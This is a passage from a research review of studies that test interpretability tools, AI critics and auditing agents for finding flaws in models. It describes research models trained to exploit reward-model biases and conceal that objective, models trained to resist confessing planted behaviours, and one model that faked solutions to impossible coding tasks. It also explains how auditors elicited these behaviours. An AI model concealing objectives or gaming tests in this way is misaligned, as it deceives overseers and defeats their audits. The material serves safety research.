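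The study randomly assigned participants, gave everyone the same bugs and counted false alarms, so its result about the procedure is solid. The study provides weaker evidence about explanations, because both groups had an explanation. People could spend between 10 and 40 minutes on each of the two parts, so the procedure may have worked partly by getting them to spend longer on the task.

### The studies side by side

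The table shows how each study handled the problems discussed in the design sections. A dash means not assessed.

| Study | Design and sample | Distinct flaws or cases | Comparison | Order | Task difficulty | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weerts and colleagues, first experiment | Same people in both conditions, 102 | 10 alerts | Prediction without SHAP | SHAP always second | Same alerts | Only as part of accuracy |
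| Weerts and colleagues, second experiment | Crossover, 57 | 14 alerts | Prediction without SHAP | Cancels if both groups had the same set order | Sets swapped between groups | Only as part of accuracy |
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2020 | 54 people | 4 kinds of defect | – | – | – | – |
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2022 | Parallel groups of practitioners | – | Not knowing about the signal | One condition each | – | Found in the explanations |
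| Im and colleagues | Parallel groups, 42 | 1 defective model | No explanation | One condition each | Same questions | Only as part of accuracy |
| Casper and colleagues, 2023 | Parallel groups, 1,000 | 12 trojans | Other tools and guessing | One condition each | Same trojans | Not measured |
| Casper and colleagues, 2024 | 100 people per entry, plus 5 expert teams | 12 trojans, plus 4 secret ones | The earlier record | One condition each | Same trojans | Not measured |
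| Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues | Same people in all conditions, 15 | 60 slices, 5 types of object | Random errors | Random order | Objects rotated | Measured |
| Kaur and colleagues | 11 interviews, then parallel groups, 197 | 6 data problems | Reversed labels (survey only) | One condition each | Same data | Not measured |
| Khanna and colleagues | Parallel groups, 65 | 10 bugs | Same explanation, no procedure | One condition each | Same bugs | Measured |

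Few of the studies were vulnerable to order effects or differences in task difficulty, because most assigned each person to one condition and gave everyone the same tasks. The common weaknesses were testing people on few distinct flaws, using a comparison that didn't isolate the tool's effect, and not counting false alarms separately.

### Which findings survive

The best-supported positive finding is that Domino helps people describe where a model actually fails. The study used a sensible comparison and naturally occurring errors, and it checked every report. The finding also holds when missing descriptions count against it. But the study covered only 15 students, one model and five types of object.

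It is also fairly clear that synthesized images can reveal a planted trigger if the trigger is a patch or an object. People recognized such triggers far more often than chance, and several teams identified secret triggers without a list of options. But trojans are unusually strong associations, as the researchers warn, and having a clean model for comparison is a large advantage. The results support using these tools to find trojans in image classifiers, but offer little support for other uses.

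The negative result of the first SHAP experiment shows that the explanations added at most a few points of accuracy on its ten alerts. The finding that people don't detect unknown spurious correlations from attributions is plausible, and measurements of the attributions themselves support it. The evidence that methods fail on style trojans is also convincing, because nine methods and four further entries all had trouble with them.

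Two other negative results are usually overstated. The SHAP crossover and the oracle experiment both found no significant benefit, but both are compatible with gains of around 20 points. People did fail to decode the oracle, but it may still have helped them.

The tools that did best, Domino and feature synthesis, gather evidence about a model's general behavior, while those that did worst annotate one prediction at a time. The weak results for SHAP values in the Airbnb experiment and for heat maps in the age-guessing one fit this pattern. The study with imaginary animals is an exception, because its concept explanations drew on many images but badly misled people. The tasks could also explain the pattern, since judging whether one prediction is right often takes knowledge of the world that no explanation of the model can supply.

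Research since 2025 has weakened the case for extending the trojan results to other flaws. The tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested had helped with planted behaviors but not with natural ones, and the tools in *Pando* had mixed results even on planted rules. However, AI agents rather than people used the tools in both studies. The objection about planted flaws applies less to the Domino result because its errors were natural, but that result concerns an image model from 2023, and a language model's failures may not fall as neatly into groups that a person can name.

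## Studies of AI critics and of audits for planted flaws

People who use Domino or SHAP have to interpret the output, while an AI critic describes the suspected flaw in words.

### Critiques of summaries and code

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to critique summaries of a text. Evaluators who could read the whole text found about 50% more flaws when they saw the critiques. The critiques helped them find both natural flaws, in summaries written by models and by people, and planted flaws, in summaries that people had deliberately made misleading. This is reassuring because some interpretability tools have helped with planted flaws but not with natural ones.

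The 50% figure needs to be reported with a false-alarm rate, since evaluators who accept a critic's mistaken objections will also report more flaws. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the measurements suggest that even large models can detect flaws that they leave out of their critiques. An evaluator who stops looking after reading the critique could therefore miss a flaw they would have found alone.

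McAleese and colleagues compared people, CriticGPT and the two together, which helps separate what each contributes. CriticGPT caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone but reported fewer nonexistent ones. The critic seems to have found most of the bugs, and the people removed some of its false reports. Removing them can be valuable. If a critic reports 80 real bugs and 60 false ones (invented numbers), 57% of its reports are right. A person who removes half of the false ones raises that to 73%.

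The preference results are weaker evidence because, as McAleese and colleagues themselves argue, raters respond partly to style. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* reports that a second reviewer preferred critiques by a person using CriticGPT to those by an unassisted person more than 60% of the time.

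### When the AI knows more than its overseer

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested whether ordinary people can still improve on a model that usually beats them. They collected answers from more than 420 people to 1,886 questions about expert knowledge, facts, long texts and possible deception. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer. On the 952 questions in the main comparison, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority answer was right 49.9% of the time.

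The researchers then used the human answer when the model's confidence was low and the human's was high. This rule scored 69.3%, a gain of about four questions out of 952. The gain was small for two reasons. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached only about 78%. The model was also about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, and on the questions about deception, its confidence was unrelated to whether it was right.

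In another condition, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, for questions where the model was least confident. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, while the model alone scored 37.7%. With 122 questions, that lead over the model is less than one question.

| | Share of questions | Gain from seeing the model's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 38% | 17.4 points (p = 0.006) |
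| Model wrong | 62% | 5.3 points (p = 0.213) |

About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from questions the model had already answered correctly. Xu and colleagues conclude that people mostly adopted correct suggestions instead of catching errors. This is plausible and fits the explanation Recchia and colleagues gave for earlier results. But the suggestions may well have helped people catch some errors too. The p-values imply a 95% confidence interval of about −3 to 14 points for the gain on questions the model got wrong, and the difference between this gain and the gain on questions it got right has a p-value of about 0.11 if the two estimates are independent.

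In a third condition, the model split each question into about nine smaller ones, and people answered those it was uncertain about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long stories, but every answer about deception was wrong. The smaller questions were about the content of the conversations, such as gardening advice, and not about whether the AI in them was behaving suspiciously. This part of the study included only about ten questions from each of the three deception datasets, so the exact score is unreliable. But the cause of the failure is clear enough, and a small pilot could have revealed it.

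### Errors that experts have marked

To test a critic properly, researchers need answers with known errors. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets containing about 2,400 items in total that experts judged reliable. The datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law, surgery and Lojban. For most of the flawed solutions, the datasets record where the error is or what is wrong.

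This lets researchers separate judging that a solution is flawed from naming its flaw, much as Lim and colleagues separated detecting an error from locating it. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but worse at naming the error.

Recchia and colleagues also measured how often experts without AI help named the flaw:

| Material | Experts | Best AI model |
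|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | 34% | 80% |
| Arguments about whether code is correct | 60% | 77% |
| Such arguments with the right verdict but faulty reasoning | 26% | 40% |
| Sentences about US law | 59% | 82% |
| Sentences about Lojban | 87% | 87% |
| Sentences about surgery | 85% | 82% |

The table doesn't show that AI is better than doctors at finding errors, because the medical score comes from a single clinician and the surgery score is the majority view of three clinicians on 39 flawed sentences. A language model also judged whether each description matched the experts' notes, and its judgments may have been biased toward some writing styles.

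The expert scores are more useful for planning. In a study of a critic for doctors, the doctors would have plenty of room to improve on the medical answers but little on the surgery sentences. The medical errors also have the advantage that models made them naturally, whereas experts or models wrote the flawed solutions in the science and mathematics datasets on purpose. All five datasets are public, so researchers should check whether a newer critic was trained on the answers.

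### Four teams and one model

Auditing a model is harder than checking a single answer because auditors have to decide where to look. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), four teams of researchers investigated a model without knowing how a separate group had trained it.

That group had started with Claude 3.5 Haiku and invented 52 biases of reward models, the AI systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes with chocolate. The group taught the model that all 52 biases were real and trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited biases it had not been trained to exploit, so the group concluded that it had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models. The group then trained it to hide this objective.

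After a period of open investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviors. The team had to explain its cause and list the model's other behaviors with the same cause. The three teams that had a sample of the training data succeeded, and the fourth, which had no training data, failed.

The teams' access to the model itself also varied. They used these methods, among others:

- They chatted with the model and listed its odd responses.
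- They asked it to rate its own personality. It gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy.
- They began its answer for it with text that looked like private notes. It sometimes continued by mentioning that it should keep quiet about reward models.
- They used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into features that each tend to respond to one recognizable concept.

The successful teams all found the small part of the training data that described the biases. The fastest team succeeded after one researcher had worked for 90 minutes. That researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features it activated until one led to the right documents.

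The tool seemed to have extracted information hidden in the model. Anthropic then tried a simple alternative, a search that ranks training documents by how close their meaning is to a query. Given the same sentence, the search found the documents just as well as the tool. But only the tool connected a suspicious omelette recipe to reward-model biases, because some of the features active when the model wrote the recipe were about those biases. A search for the recipe returned only recipes.

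Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance, and a simple calculation supports the warning. If one of the four teams was going to fail regardless of access to the training data, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without access. The result therefore has a p-value of 0.25, even though no other result could have favored the training data more clearly.

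Splitting the four teams evenly wouldn't have been enough either. If the researchers had given a tool to two teams chosen at random, and only those two had succeeded, the two-sided p-value would have been 0.33. With eight teams, four on each side, the same perfect result would give 0.03. In the actual game, nobody assigned the sparse autoencoder at random, so its success could reflect the researcher who used it.

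Using only one model also limits how precisely a study can estimate a tool's effect across flaws in general. The earlier formula for the variance of that effect includes Vt/Q, where Q is the number of flaws. With a single flaw and the invented value of 0.04 for Vt, the standard error is at least 20 percentage points, however many teams take part.

A randomized comparison of teams is possible but takes far more people. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* randomly assigned 288 people to 103 teams, which checked whether published social science results could be reproduced. Teams with AI assistance did better than teams led by AI, but not than teams without AI. An audit with that many teams would be extremely expensive, and nobody could repeat it with the same people once they knew the answer.

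### AI agents as auditors

AuditBench replaces the teams with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat an audit as often as they like. Sheshadri and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 investigate each of their 56 models 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. The agent could chat with the model in every run. At the end of each run, the agent made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

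Some tools let the agent prompt the model in unusual ways, such as having it continue raw text, write the user's side of a conversation or finish an answer the agent had begun. In the automated versions, another AI model wrote 20 or 100 prompts and the agent received all the results.

| What the agent had besides chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text, user messages or begun answers, with prompts by the agent | About 35% |
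| Raw text, automated | 58.0% |
| User messages, automated | 53.2% |
| Begun answers, automated | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, a tool that stages test conversations | 30.9% |
| Answers after pushing the activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

Five interpretability tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost 4 points on models with stronger training against confessing.

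The researchers also scored each tool without an investigation. They applied it to fixed prompts, gave the output to the same kind of AI model and asked for ten guesses. As mentioned earlier, good scores on this test didn't always carry over to the full audits. The records of those audits show what went wrong:

- In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, the agent never used it. On behaviors that the automated version reliably exposed, the agent succeeded in only about 15% of runs with the manual one.
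- When the agent had read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often as usual. Half of these runs spent questions on ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that the agent rarely raised on its own.
- One model faked its solutions to impossible programming problems. A sparse autoencoder showed features about competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code.

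An average over all the behaviors can hide large differences between them. With Petri's summaries, the agent recognized a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them, a gain of 38 percentage points. But it recognized a model's strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs with the summaries, compared with 60 without them, a loss of 36 points. These are probably among the most extreme cases, but they suggest that the invented standard deviation of 20 points between flaws isn't too high.

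A study with people should avoid a weakness in this scoring. Every model has a planted behavior and nine wrong guesses carry no penalty, so a long list of suspicions can score as well as a precise audit. Running the agent on the original model, without a planted behavior, would show how often ten guesses include the right answer by luck.

### Three tools that did no better than reading

Karvonen and colleagues tested interpretability tools on behaviors that nobody had planted. In one example, the model Gemma had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). It misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 answers. After the researchers renamed the inputs to "a" and "b", it did so in 1 of 30.

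The researchers used thousands of such experiments to build a set of 1,294 claims that a particular edit to the prompt would change Gemma's behavior. A claim counted as true if the edit changed how often the behavior occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. An AI agent read the conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the tool conditions, the agent could also consult a tool up to five times.

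The score is the chance that the agent gives a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one, so guessing would give 0.5:

| Agent | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

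(An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. The natural language autoencoder is the tool that describes activations in sentences.)

This null result is much more informative than most because even a cautious calculation, which treats the scores with and without a tool as unrelated, rules out gains of more than about 0.03 for Claude Opus 4.8. The true limit is slightly higher because several claims can come from one investigation. More tool calls, longer outputs and overnight automatic prompt improvement by Claude Fable 5 didn't help either.

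The tools did change the agent's answers. With the natural language autoencoder, Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. Its sensitivity (d′) barely changed, from 1.26 to 1.21, while its response criterion (c) rose from 0.02 to 0.27. The tool made the agent less likely to say that an edit mattered, but no better at telling which edits did. It would have looked harmful in a test with only true claims and useful in one with only false claims.

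The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behavior, but the agent could already see both in the conversation. They stated that the feature caused the behavior for only 3 of 479 true claims. The descriptions sometimes misled the agent. In one case, Gemma had filled in the name of a video streamer, "xqc", because it was the default value in an unrelated part of the prompt. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and the agent wrongly concluded that the default didn't matter.

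Karvonen and colleagues also looked at four published cases in which the natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behavior. They described each behavior to two older Claude models, without the tool's output, and asked for five possible causes. The published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts for every case. The researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Still, the result shows why researchers need to compare discoveries made with a tool to guesses made without it.

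In a post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues point out that most case studies in system cards, the safety reports that AI companies publish with new models, lack such a comparison. An auditing study should therefore include a condition in which people read the same conversations without the tool. They also argue against dismissing the tools, because most behaviors in their test were simple, such as coding mistakes, while a company preparing a system card might investigate whether a model knew it was concealing something. The tools may be better at detecting such a state than at identifying what caused a behavior.

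### What changes when the auditor is an AI

Researchers can erase an agent's memory after every run, so the same agent can look for the same flaw with and without the tool. If M is the baseline score, a the agent's skill, F the ease of finding the flaw and T the effect of the tool, the expected scores are M + a + F + T with the tool and M + a + F without it, so the difference is T. This design removes practice effects, carryover and differences between task sets, so the researchers don't need a crossover design.

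Runs are also cheap enough to repeat many times. If the agent examines each of Q flaws R times in each condition, then

variance of the estimated tool effect = Vt/Q + 2Ve/(QR)

AuditBench has 14 behaviors and 64 runs per behavior for each tool. With the earlier values of 0.04 for Vt and 0.16 for Ve, the standard error is 5.7 points, and unlimited runs would lower it only to 5.3. For conclusions about only those 14 behaviors, the standard error with 64 runs would be 1.9 points.

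The formula has no term for differences between auditors because all 896 runs used the same agent. In Karvonen and colleagues' results, the natural language autoencoder barely affected two of the agents but lowered Gemini's score by 0.14. Researchers who tested only Gemini would have concluded that the tool does serious harm.

If AI models differ this much, researchers can't assume that people will respond to a tool as any of them does. An agent can read thousands of words of tool output without getting tired, so it may benefit from a tool that would overwhelm a person. People may also use a tool better than an agent does. Sparse autoencoders gave AuditBench's agent little help overall, while a human researcher used one to solve the auditing game in 90 minutes. The two tests differ too much to compare directly, but they show that a tool's failure with agents isn't enough reason to abandon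 it for people.

Resetting the agent's memory also removes a benefit. If a tool teaches people a search strategy that they keep using, the lasting effect is a problem for a crossover study but valuable in practice. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed almost twice as many silent defects in their second round, and a reset agent could not improve in this way. However, if AI agents will do the real audits, tests with those agents are direct evidence, and a study with people would measure something else.

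### Simulated participants in a pilot

Agents can also help researchers prepare a study with people. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, built software that turns a description of an experiment into a program and runs it with language models in place of human participants. The researcher decides what each simulated participant remembers, and can keep a question out of its memory so that asking about confidence halfway through doesn't affect later answers.

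Twelve social scientists each tried the software on a published study they knew well. It flagged 98 missing, unclear or conflicting details across the 12 studies, and one researcher learned that a paper's methods section described a different rating scale from the one the experiment used. All 12 wanted to use the software before collecting data from people. This is good evidence that experienced researchers find it useful, but the evaluation didn't test whether tasks that are hard for simulated participants are also hard for people. Liu and colleagues say claims about people still require human data.

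The results from Xu and colleagues allow a rough check of whether an AI model can predict what people will find difficult, although GPT-5-mini was answering as itself and not imitating a person. Across their eight groups of questions, the correlation between the model's accuracy and people's is about 0.9. A model can therefore give a fair idea of which broad kinds of task people will find harder, but it is a poor guide to how well they will score. On questions from the BIG-Bench collection, the model was right 62% of the time and people 30%. Under the earlier rule for adjusting difficulty, a pilot with the model would have led researchers to make these questions harder, which could have pushed people's scores to the floor. The eight groups also differ greatly from one another, so the correlation may be much weaker among eight flaws of a similar type.

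The auditing group could first run its whole study with simulated auditors to test the instructions, the assignment to sequences, the scoring rules and the analysis code before any real auditor takes part. It could then have an agent look for each flaw many times using only chat. A flaw that the agent finds in 60 of 64 runs may be too easy, and one that it never finds may not show up in conversation, so the group should inspect both. The group still needs about ten human testers to set the time limit and the final difficulty, because an agent's speed does not predict how long a person will take.
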